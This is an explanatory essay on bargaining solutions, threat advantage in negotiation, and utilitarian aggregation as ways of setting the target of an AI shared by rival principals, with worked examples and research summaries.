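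In a moral parliament, the fallback can matter more than credence. Suppose a person has 1% credence in one theory and 99% in another, and each theory has its own favourite option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula implies that the 1% theory gets its favourite outright if two conditions hold. The fallback must be no worse for the 1% theory than the other theory's favourite. For the 99% theory, the drop from the other theory's favourite to the fallback must be more than 99 times the drop from its own favourite to the other theory's. They note that this happens because the 99% theory has a very weak bargaining position.

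### Guarantees, equal shares and lotteries

The fallback could also be what each party can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. This requires it to be settled who controls what. If Ana and Ben each own half of the hardware and can each run that half alone, she can guarantee herself 0.5 and he can guarantee himself 0.71. If the hardware needs both their passwords, neither can guarantee more than 0. A party can improve its guarantee by gaining control of a part that the others can't replace.

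The guarantee also depends on how hostile the others might be. Treutlein proposes a version in which the others may form groups and choose any plan efficient for the group, but may not act merely to do harm. In the three-party example, this gives each party a fallback of 5, so the third party no longer claims a benefit that depended on the other two staying apart. This rule requires a test for what counts as a threat. One legal test, from *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016), is whether the action would have happened if nobody could have made a threat.

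An equal division of resources ignores the parties' strength. It assumes that they have equal claims and that the resource can be divided. The second assumption holds for computing hours but not for a single decision about what an AI will refuse to do. When Ana and Ben want only capacity, the even split is already efficient, so they have nothing to bargain about. If there were two kinds of resource and each of them wanted a different kind, both could gain by trading from equal shares. The rule favours small parties over large ones, since a principal that represents a million people gets the same share as one that represents ten. A principal could also get a larger share by registering as two.

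If the fallback is random dictatorship and the talks fail, a lottery picks one party and the AI carries out that party's favourite policy. For Ana and Ben, with even odds, this is the coin flip in the first table. Every party is then guaranteed at least its chance of getting its favourite policy. The lottery favours parties with extreme aims, which can hold out for a good chance of their ideal outcome. Unless the odds follow population or credence, splitting one party into two can also raise its total chance of being picked. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the fallback is undefined if the chosen party has two equally good favourites and the other parties care which one is carried out.

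### Predicting the fallback or stipulating it

A fallback can be predicted or stipulated. A predicted fallback is a forecast of what would happen without an agreement, such as a race or separate AI systems. A stipulated fallback is a starting point that someone has declared fair, such as an equal division. Switching the AI off could be either, depending on whether anyone could and would do it.

Esteban and Sákovics treat the outcome of conflict as a fact that "cannot be freely chosen by the modeler". Anyone forecasting an agreement has to do this. But a designer who builds the forecast into an AI's target also builds in whatever produced it, including past conquest or theft. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein say their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be.

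A stipulated fallback can fail because a strong party may ignore it. Suppose again that Ana has a 90% chance of winning a race for the whole capacity. With the race as the fallback, the Nash solution gives her 95% of the capacity and Ben 5%. If the stipulated fallback were an equal division, each would be due half, but Ana would rather race, and Ben would be left with no agreement and a 10% chance of winning.

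The designer can get a result between these by stipulating that the AI stays off if the principals fail to agree, and treating the race as an exit option. The Nash solution then gives Ana exactly the 90% she could expect from racing, and Ben keeps 10%, twice as much as before. In practice, Ana would need slightly more than 90% to have a reason to stay.

The principals would accept a wider range of agreements if failing to agree would destroy much of the AI's value. If racing would destroy 40% of that value, Ana could expect only 0.54 from racing. She would then accept the 0.667 she gets from bargaining when the fallback is an AI that stays off, but she would still reject an even split. A stipulated fallback can hold without enforcement if every party prefers the resulting agreement to leaving.

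Experiments suggest that fallbacks affect bargaining less than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain with randomly drawn, unequal fallbacks. Participants responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in their own fallback and their opponent's. In a follow-up, Anbarci had participants earn their fallbacks, and they still made too little use of strong positions. A designer who puts predicted fallbacks into the Nash formula may therefore give parties with strong fallbacks more than human negotiators would. But governments may not show the same restraint when bargaining over a system that could decide their security.

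### Who could stipulate it?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever fallback makes the method give satisfactory verdicts. When one person is morally uncertain, this raises little problem of authority, because that person can judge the verdicts. Among several principals, choosing a fallback by its verdicts would be close to choosing the winner, since anyone who can work out the table at the start of this section can see which fallback suits them.

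The company that builds the AI can in practice write a fallback into it, but it has its own interests and usually a contract with one of the principals. A court or legislature has a better claim to set the fallback if all the principals live under its laws, and it can also stop Ana from leaving to race, but no court or legislature has that authority over both the United States and China.

The remaining option is for the principals to set the fallback themselves in a founding agreement. This raises the same problem, because the founding agreement is also a bargain, and its fallback is whatever happens if nobody signs. Ana won't accept a clause protecting Ben unless the whole agreement is still better for her than her alternatives. She may be more generous if she signs before she knows how strong her bargaining position will be.

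Founders can also set a fallback without noticing. Forethought's draft constitution, for example, requires large majorities for decisions on the AI's target. Once a first target is in place, such a rule makes that target the fallback, so every member that likes it has a reason to let later talks fail.

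## Does bargaining reward those who can threaten?

A party can also change the fallback on purpose. If Ana can make failed talks worse for Ben than for herself, he has a reason to concede more. The better terms she gets this way are her threat advantage, which is the basis of the main moral objection to bargaining.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cover threats. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe his model as having two stages. First, each party commits to an action to take if the talks fail, and these actions together determine the fallback. Then the parties choose an efficient policy and share the gains over that fallback. Each party can foresee how they will share the gains, so it picks its threat for the effect on the bargain, even if it would hate to carry it out.

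### A threat that nobody carries out

Suppose cooperating over the shared AI is worth 10 to Ana and Ben together. They can pay each other in money, and each values every extra unit of it equally. Payoffs are then transferable, meaning Ana and Ben can divide the 10 however they like. If failed talks would leave both with 0, each gets 5.

Now suppose that Ana can sabotage Ben's computers, which would lower his payoff by 5 and hers by 1. If she commits to doing this whenever talks fail, the fallback is (−1, −5). An agreement raises the total from −6 to 10, and each party gets half of the gain of 16. Ana ends up with −1 + 8 = 7 and Ben with −5 + 8 = 3. Her threat moves 2 units from him to her, even though she never carries it out.

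Kohlberg and Neyman give a shortcut, which they credit to Lloyd Shapley. Each party gets half of the largest possible total, plus or minus half the lead the stronger party could secure in a fight. Here the shares are 10/2 + 4/2 = 7 and 10/2 − 4/2 = 3. Ana therefore gains half the difference between the harm her threat would do to Ben and the harm it would do to her.

| If talks fail | Fallback (Ana, Ben) | Ana gets | Ben gets |
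|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can hurt the other | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana can cost Ben 5, at a cost of 1 to herself | −1, −5 | 7 | 3 |
| Ana can cost Ben 5, at a cost of 5 to herself | 0, 0 or −5, −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each can cost the other 5, at a cost of 1 | −6, −6 | 5 | 5 |

Ben can restore the even split by gaining the same ability to sabotage, but if bargaining then broke down, each of them would be left at −6. Ana would give up as much as 2 to be able to sabotage, and Ben would give up as much as 2 for protection against it, but these sacrifices wouldn't make the AI more useful.

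Threats also work when the parties can't pay each other. In the earlier example of dividing computing capacity, suppose Ana can ensure that if bargaining fails, Ben loses 0.5 and she loses 0.1. Her share rises from 0.667 to 0.787 under the Nash solution, from 0.618 to 0.681 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and from 0.618 to 0.822 under the egalitarian solution. The egalitarian solution, which protected Ben best when the AI improved, rewards this threat the most.

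### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) turns the calculation into a general formula, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value. The formula splits a situation into two imaginary games. In the first, Ana and Ben are a team and each receives half of their combined payoff, so both want the largest total. In the second, each subtracts the other's payoff from their own and receives half the result, so whatever one gains the other loses. A player's CoCo value is their share of the largest total in the team game plus their result in the competitive game when both play it as well as they can. In the sabotage example, the team game is worth 5 to each, and the competitive game is worth 2 to Ana and −2 to Ben.

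The CoCo value rewards people for helping as well as for being able to hurt. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a player can either do nothing or make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and gives the other player $3. Under the CoCo value, she makes the sacrifice and he pays her $2, so each ends up $1 ahead.

Kalai and Kalai also compared three older methods in which the parties choose their threats. Nash's method used the Nash solution, Raiffa's used the egalitarian solution, and one by Kalai and Rosenthal used Kalai–Smorodinsky. With two parties and transferable payoffs, all three give the CoCo value. In such cases a designer has to change the fallback to remove threat advantage, because swapping one solution for another won't remove it. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the restrictions to two parties and to transferable payoffs exclude many important applications. Governments sharing an AI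 could trade money or chips, but probably no constant exchange rate would cover everything they care about.

Kohlberg and Neyman extended the value to any number of parties by considering every way of dividing them into two opposing camps. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves, and the regulator's position is worth 25% of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42% together, but if approval from either is enough, they are worth 8.5% together. By this measure, a founding agreement that gives members vetoes over a joint project gives them something valuable to bargain with, though each veto is worth much less if there is a second way to get approval.

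### Two musicians

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. His *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) imagines two neighbours who disturb each other by playing music. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, want to divide the evenings fairly. If they can't take turns, Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence.

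Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains Braithwaite's method. It measures how far each combination of choices puts one musician ahead of the other, and works out the lead that would result if each tried to get as far ahead as he could. It recommends the arrangement that is best for both while preserving that lead, which is also how the CoCo value works. Matthew gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Measuring a lead requires a common unit for the two men's utilities. Braithwaite derived one from the geometry of the problem, but Suppes doubted that geometry would persuade the men to follow the recommendation.

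In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objected that Matthew gets more time purely because he prefers cacophony to silence. In Rawls's more extreme version of the example, Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how amoral egoists behave, but denied that it could explain what fairness is.

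*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) gives a later version of the argument, objecting that Braithwaite's analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point. Rawls notes that trial by combat also settles whose claim wins, but that people adopt principles of justice to avoid relying on force and cunning. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes another passage in which Rawls applies the same point to political power, wealth and natural talent.

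A party can have a threat advantage without threatening anyone, as the drummer does. He would drum even if it put no pressure on Luke, so a rule against blackmail wouldn't remove his advantage. Rawls's objection is decisive against using such a bargain to define fairness. It has less force if the aim is only an agreement that two rivals will sign in place of an arms race, which is Critch's case for bargaining.

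### Would a strong party keep an agreement that ignored its power?

Defenders of threat advantage can reply that strong parties won't keep an agreement that gives them too little. A similar view, which Rawls traces back at least to the Greek Sophists, is that justice is a pact between egoists that lasts only while their power is balanced. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives a modern version of the argument, in which the fallback if talks fail should be predicted rather than stipulated. The commenter adds that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent, and suggests estimating the fallback from negotiations that did fail.

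This defence doesn't work in the sabotage example. Suppose the agreement divides the 10 evenly and ignores Ana's ability to hurt Ben. If she walks out, she gets 0 by leaving his computers alone or −1 by attacking them, so she has no reason to give up her 5. The defence is sound when strength means being able to take something, as when Ana has a 90% chance of winning a race for the whole capacity, but it is much weaker when she can only destroy what Ben has.

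Ana might still refuse the even split in the hope that Ben gives in. Her threat then has value only because she expects it to work, and that expectation can become self-fulfilling if they bargain repeatedly. Carrying out the threat once leaves her 6 worse off, with −1 instead of 5. If Ben always gives in afterwards, she gains 2 in each later bargain and is ahead overall after the fourth of these. Governments that will deal with each other for decades are in this position. Two parties that set an AI's target once, with no chance to revise it, gain less from a reputation for ruthlessness.

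### When someone carries out a threat

In Nash's model the parties always agree, so nobody carries out a threat. In practice, talks can fail because Ben thinks Ana is bluffing, or because both have committed to incompatible demands. Suppose her threat creates a one-in-five chance that talks fail and she attacks. Her expected payoff is still 5.4, more than the 5 she would get without threatening, but Ben's falls from 5 to 1.4 and the expected total from 10 to 6.8.

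Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), raise the same problem for the long-term future. They think groups with different moral views could gain enormously from trade. For example, people who want a familiar sort of utopia could have the Milky Way and people who want as much wellbeing as possible could have all the other reachable galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

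Threats could undo the gains from trade. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Even if threats are rarely carried out, those that are could destroy much of the value of trade, because on many moral views bad outcomes count for more than good ones, and some bad outcomes may take fewer resources to produce. Suppose that 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and that each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The harm then slightly outweighs the good done with the other 99%.

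How much this matters depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a very good future remains likely if value has an upper limit, goods and bads are weighed together, and bads don't count for much more than goods. Most of the other views they consider are more sensitive to executed threats. They add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They say that they haven't studied the subject closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

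Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that all the parties would accept an effective legal ban on threats, or that it would last. The sabotage example suggests why. Ana would lose 2 under a ban, so she would want 2 in return for signing it, which is exactly what her threat would have gained her. A ban has better prospects if the parties can hurt each other equally. Each then gets 5 with or without it, and it removes the danger of a breakdown, which would leave each with −6.

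A ban works by increasing what people lose if they carry out a threat. If Ana expected a penalty of 4 for sabotage, she would lose as much as Ben by carrying it out, so her threat would gain her nothing. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, if a regulator who withholds approval for no valid reason expects a punishment equal to half of the lost output, the position is worth about 6% of the output instead of 25%. But a ban requires an authority that can punish violators, and there may not be one with power over rival governments.

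### Leaving threats out of the fallback

A designer who computes the bargain can ignore threats without having to punish anyone. One rule excludes any harm that a party would do only for leverage, as in the legal test described earlier. Ana's sabotage would leave her 1 worse off and gain her nothing but leverage, so the rule excludes it and the fallback returns to (0, 0). The designer has to know why a party would act, which is easy for sabotage but harder when a country says it will stop exporting chip-making equipment, since it may have security reasons as well as bargaining ones.

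If the fallback is what each party can guarantee itself, Ana does even better than she would by making the threat, because this fallback leaves out what she would lose by attacking. She can guarantee herself 0, but Ben can guarantee himself only −5, because she might attack. The resulting bargain gives her 7.5 and him 2.5. Kohlberg and Neyman criticise an older formula of Shapley's for the same flaw.

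Diffractor worries that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. If Ana acquires an option that means nothing to her and that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500. Kalai and Kalai derive the value partly from the condition that having more options never makes a party worse off, which Diffractor therefore rejects. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, the other driver will swerve. Adding a steering wheel makes the first driver worse off, because the other can now demand that they take turns. Ben might sensibly pay someone who has no choice about hurting him, but it doesn't follow that he should pay someone who chose to threaten him.

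Diffractor instead proposes that the fallback be an equilibrium, so that each party would be willing to carry out its part. If talks failed, Ana would leave Ben's computers alone because interfering with them would lower her own payoff by 1. The fallback is therefore (0, 0), and the bargain gives each of them 5. The designer needs to know the parties' payoffs but not their motives.

Diffractor presents this as an open problem, partly because there can be several equilibria. Suppose that after talks fail, Ana and Ben each decide whether to insist on using a certain data centre. If only one insists, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get −5 each, and if both yield, they get 2 each. In one equilibrium Ben yields, and dividing the 10 from that fallback gives Ana 6.5 and Ben 3.5. In another Ana yields and the figures are reversed. The choice of fallback therefore shifts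 3 units between them, more than the sabotage did. They could let a coin toss decide who yields, which would give each 5, but someone has to justify using a fair coin. With more than two parties, it is also unclear whether those outside a coalition would act together or separately.

An equilibrium fallback can also reward a party for wanting to do harm. If Ana gained 0.1 from attacking Ben's computers instead of losing 1, she would attack if talks failed, and the bargain would give her 7.55 and Ben 2.45. A commenter on the post points out that parties have an incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, but doesn't consider this a strong objection, since the scheme doesn't reward honest reporting anyway. The drummer benefits in the same way, because he would drum whether or not it gave him leverage. To limit his advantage, someone has to decide how much noise a neighbour is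 entitled to make.

### Refusing to give in

Ben could also commit in advance to refusing any deal that is worse for him because of a threat. If Ana knows he will hold out for 5, threatening him can only bring her −1, so she does better by settling. This assumes that Ben can bind himself and that Ana finds out in time.

If she commits first, or doesn't believe him, he gets −5 instead of the 3 he could have had by giving in. Suppose his refusal usually deters her and they split the 10 evenly, but she sometimes makes the threat anyway and carries it out. On average, refusing is better for Ben than giving in only if she does this less than 20% of the time. He also has to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. If he treats Ana's honest warning that she would do better elsewhere as extortion, he will lose deals that would have helped them both.

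An AI delegate might make his refusal more credible if Ana could inspect how it would behave, but Ana could use such a delegate to do the same for her threats. Another comment on Diffractor's post argues that an agent choosing its whole policy in advance should plan to take the harsh option if talks fail, because that plan gets it more. Better ways of making commitments therefore help whichever party uses them first, which may be the one making threats.

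### Making executed threats less harmful

A more modest approach is to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties' delegates bargain that leave everyone at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. One version uses surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann discussed in 2018 as a way to deflect threats.

Suppose Ben instructs the AI delegate that bargains for him to treat the deletion of a worthless file as seriously as an attack on his computers. Ana can then threaten to delete the file instead of attacking. If the delegate gives in as often as before, she gets the same terms. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Ben loses the worthless file instead of 5 units of payoff. If there is a one-in-five chance of this happening, his expected payoff rises from 1.4 to 2.4. Ana is no worse off as long as deleting the file is no worse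 for her than carrying out an attack.

Ben's payoff is still well below 5, because extortion is as profitable as before. The method also depends on Ana believing that the delegate will respond to the new threat as it would have responded to the old one. Ben will be tempted to have the delegate refuse her demands when she threatens only a file. If Ana suspects this, she will go back to threatening his computers. But if he can convince her that the delegate's response will be the same, she has no reason to oppose the arrangement, whereas a ban on threats would lower her payoff by 2.

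## How does a bargain differ from maximising total welfare?

The main rival to bargaining as a way of setting a shared AI's target is the utilitarian sum, which adds up the parties' utilities using weights chosen in advance. Unlike a bargain, it doesn't depend on what each party would get if they failed to agree. Ana could raise her share under the Nash solution by threatening Ben, but the split with the highest total utility stays at x = 0.75 whatever she threatens. A well-known theorem supports the utilitarian sum.

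### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who ranks policies on behalf of a group. He made three assumptions:

- Each member ranks lotteries by their average utility.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by an average, using a single number for how good each outcome is for the group.
- If every member is indifferent between two policies, so is the planner. In a stronger version, the planner also prefers any policy that some members prefer and nobody opposes.

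Harsanyi proved that the planner's number must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states this result formally, with the further condition that the outcomes are varied enough.

Because the planner is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are, a policy's value to the group can depend only on the pair of utilities it gives them. Suppose the AI tosses a coin between two policies. Ana gets the average of her two utilities, Ben gets the average of his, and the group's value is the average of the two policies' values. The same holds for any other odds. Averaging the pairs therefore always averages the group's values, which is possible only if the group's value is a weighted sum of the two utilities plus a constant. The stronger version of the last assumption makes the weights positive.

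*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to motivate a common way of training language models, in which a single reward function stands for the sum of all users' utilities. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a planner who departs slightly from the unanimity condition still ends up close to a weighted sum. But the theorem's conclusion fails when the parties hold different beliefs about what will happen, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes.

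A supporter of bargaining has to reject one of the assumptions, and it should be the assumption that the planner ranks lotteries by an average. Suppose the AI can carry out only one of two plans, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to Ana and Ben. Their expected utilities sum to 1 under either plan and under a coin toss between them, but the product of their expected utilities is 0 under either plan and 0.25 under the coin toss. Ranking by the product therefore favours the coin toss over both plans, whereas someone who ranks lotteries by an average can never prefer a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue more generally that no ranking by an average yields either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

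If Ana and Ben have equal claims, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking Ana, even though the expected total welfare is the same. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Peter Diamond's 1967 paper, which raised this objection, among several that question how the theorem treats equity. The averaging condition is plausible for one person choosing for herself, but it less obviously applies to an agreement between two people.

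### Who sets the weights?

Accepting all of Harsanyi's assumptions doesn't settle the AI's target, because his theorem leaves the weights open, as Peitler and Schlag point out. Critch proved that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of utilities. This is because the AI can use lotteries, which makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. At any efficient point, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

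So the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum. Each party's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain over the fallback, so the party that gains least has the largest weight. The table gives the weights, scaled to add up to 1, for several of the splits discussed so far.

| Rule and fallback | x | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
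| Nash, the AI stays off | 0.667 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, the AI stays off | 0.618 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nash, Ana has a machine worth 0.3 to her | 0.767 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Nash, Ben has a machine worth 0.5 to him | 0.411 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

A utilitarian first fixes the weight given to each party's welfare and accepts whatever split follows, whereas in a bargain the fallback and the shape of the feasible set determine the weights.

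Fixed weights can leave one party with nothing when the AI improves. In the earlier example with a joint plan worth 0.75 to each party, an upgrade added a plan worth 2 to Ana and nothing to Ben. With equal weights, the AI runs the new plan because its total of 2 is more than the joint plan's 1.5, and Ben gets 0. The Nash solution gives him 0.60.

Fixed weights can also give a party less than it would have without an agreement. If Ben has a machine worth 0.7 to him, x = 0.75 leaves him with only 0.5, so he refuses the agreement. A designer can prevent this by maximising the sum subject to a minimum for each party. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that, in their model, setting such a minimum is equivalent to giving extra weight to any party who would otherwise fall below it. Guaranteeing Ben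 0.7 lowers x to 0.51, as would counting his utility 1.4 times as much as Ana's. This is the same split as when the machine was only an exit option in the bargain.

### Doubling Ben's numbers

"Equal weights" mean nothing until someone has fixed the units for each person's welfare. Doubling Ben's numbers would double his weight in the sum without changing his behaviour.

| Rule, with the AI off as the fallback | x with Ben's numbers halved | x with Ben's numbers as given | x with Ben's numbers doubled |
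|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.938 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0.390 | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

With Ben's numbers doubled, the total is x + 2√(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0, where Ana gets nothing. The egalitarian split instead gives Ana more than before, because Ben now needs less capacity to reach any given number. Doubling Ben's numbers is the same as doubling his weight, and *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) similarly notes that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem can be absorbed into the units. A designer can therefore choose Ben's unit so that the unweighted sum is highest at any chosen split that leaves him some capacity.

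### Putting everyone on the same scale

A utilitarian can respond by rescaling everyone's numbers in a standard way before adding them. One method, range normalisation, sets each party's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Ana's and Ben's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so the sum is still highest at x = 0.75. Rescaling would give the same result whatever units they had started with.

Peitler and Schlag derive this method from conditions that require the planner to rank lotteries by an average, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. Further conditions limit how far a comparison between two options can depend on other options. Depending on which influence these conditions allow, the range covers either the options now available or every alternative that could arise in the setting.

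Using the menu to set each person's utility range makes the result fragile. Suppose again that the regulator forbids any split that gives Ana more than two-thirds of the capacity. If the AI must use all its capacity, Ben's lowest possible utility rises from 0 to 0.58. His range shrinks by more than Ana's, so each unit of his original utility counts for more, and Ana's share x drops from 0.75 to 0.38. But if the menu also includes leaving the AI off, Ben's lowest utility is still 0 and only Ana's range shrinks. The sum is then highest at x = 0.667, the most the regulator permits, so adding an option that nobody wants shifts more than a quarter of the capacity to Ana.

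Normalising over every possible alternative avoids this, since a ban doesn't change which alternatives are conceivable. But someone has to decide which ones are, and the parties have a stake in that decision. Suppose Ana gets the designer to include a plan worth −1 to Ben and 0 to her. This doubles Ben's range, so his original numbers count for half as much and x rises to 0.94. The same tactic worked against the Nash solution when the fallback was each party's worst point.

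Variance normalisation divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation across all the options, instead of using just the two extremes. If every split from 0 to 1 counts equally, the standard deviation is 0.289 for Ana and 0.236 for Ben. Ben's utilities therefore go up relative to Ana's, and the sum is highest at x = 0.625. If the designer measures the spread using only the plans "everything for Ana" and "everything for Ben", the two standard deviations are equal and the best x returns to 0.75. So this method depends less on a single extreme option, but it depends on how many times the designer counts each kind of option.

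### Does independence of units ignore need?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions need no common scale for comparing the parties' welfare, which their supporters count as a strength. Critics reply that such a rule doesn't distinguish a party that badly needs something from one that would mildly like it.

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the charge with an example from the economist David Pearce. Five children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, range normalisation gives every child's preference a size of 1, so the first option wins by four to one.

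Bargaining does only a little better if the fallback is each child's less preferred option. The Nash solution is then a lottery in which the fifth child has an 80% chance of dying, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution the chance is 50%. The egalitarian solution uses a common scale but gives the worst result of the three. Because it equalises gains and four of the children can gain at most a toy, it limits the fifth child's expected gain to the value of a toy. Maximising total welfare on a common scale cures the fifth child, since one life outweighs four toys.

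A defender of the Nash solution can attribute the problem to the choice of fallback. Suppose that all five children would die without an agreement. The four healthy children then gain almost as much with 1,000 toys as with 1,001, while the fifth gains nothing unless cured, so the Nash solution cures the fifth child for certain. Peitler and Schlag get the same result from range normalisation by adding conceivable options in which one of the other children dies. Both rules then respond to need because they measure every child's gains from the same worst outcome, death.

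That works for children who could all fall ill, but it helps less when the parties' stakes differ. If a shared AI is a matter of survival for one state and a convenience for another, a rule that doesn't depend on units treats each state's whole range of outcomes as equally important. A utilitarian can give the first state's stakes more weight, but only after defending a common scale, which the second state has strong reason to dispute.

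### Which do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the two rules on people recruited online in the United States. Participants imagined that a health department was choosing among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. In one scenario, one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another saves each group $51. Maximising the sum of the savings selects the uneven proposal (203 against 153), while maximising their product selects the even one (132,651 against 10,201).

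The experiment had four conditions with 102 participants each. One condition showed each proposal's total as an area on a chart, another showed its product as a volume, a third showed both, and the fourth had no charts. Each condition produced 216 responses to the scenarios in which the rules gave different results.

| | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No charts | 54% | 17% |
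| With charts (range over three conditions) | 67–76% | 11–18% |

Random guessing would give each proposal 33%. Participants favoured the product even when they saw only the area chart, which makes the sum easy to read off. The figure without charts is less reliable, because only 42% of those participants chose the recommended proposal when both rules agreed, so many of them may not have followed the numbers. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality and a rule based only on the worst-off group, and participants preferred the product to both.

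The preference is harder to interpret, because the study gave savings in dollars or days, which are not utilities. A utilitarian who thinks that each further dollar matters less will often choose the even proposal too. In the scenario above, if the value of a saving grows with its square root, as Ben's utility does with capacity, the even proposal has the higher sum, by 21.4 to 21.1. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. They also asked for the "best compromise", which may have steered people away from lopsided proposals. The results are evidence that people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but they provide little evidence about the features of bargaining that attract most objections, because nobody in the scenarios had a better alternative or could threaten anyone.

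The choice of rule may also matter less often than one would expect from the debate. The two rules disagreed in 17% of scenarios with random numbers, but in about 0.7% (89 of 12,600) of the cases from Moral Machine, a large collection of judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare.

Moore and colleagues put the same questions to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios, when the two rules recommended the same option, it picked that option no more often than chance in three of the four conditions. Smaller models' answers were closer to chance throughout. These models are now several generations old. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) scores newer ones on two-player games, using the sum, the worst-off player's payoff and the Nash product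 as separate standards. In Chicken, the sum often ranks both drivers giving way equal to only one giving way, while the other two standards rank both giving way highest.

### Training one model for several parties

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices. The language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. Developers usually pool everybody's comparisons.

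*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows how pooling people's comparisons can miss a compromise. Half of the people value three answers, A, B and C, at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. All three answers look equally good in the pooled data, so the model may choose A or C, which half of the people value at 0. If the developer keeps the two groups' comparisons separate and maximises either the product of the groups' utilities or the lower of the two, the model picks B. Maximising the sum of the utilities would not favour B, because the sum is 1 for every answer.

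Their method, which Cai and colleagues list as Pessimistic Nash Bargaining, estimates a separate reward function for each party while assuming that all of them depend on a few shared features. For each policy, it works out the lowest welfare that is still consistent with the data, and it chooses the policy for which this figure is highest. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

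C √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features describing an answer, r is the number of shared features that matter, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C is larger when the data cover the best policy poorly. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound has the same form for the Nash product, the average and the worst-off party, so it gives no reason to reject any of them as harder to learn.

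The guarantee depends on data that developers often don't have. Every comparison must be labelled with the party that made it, parties must answer honestly and keep the same preferences, and together they must vary enough to reveal the shared features. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on how much data each person must provide. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. The product and worst-off rules treat these populations differently, so a developer can't apply them to such data. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough. The sum is also unreliable, because the share of people who prefer an answer doesn't show how strongly they prefer it.

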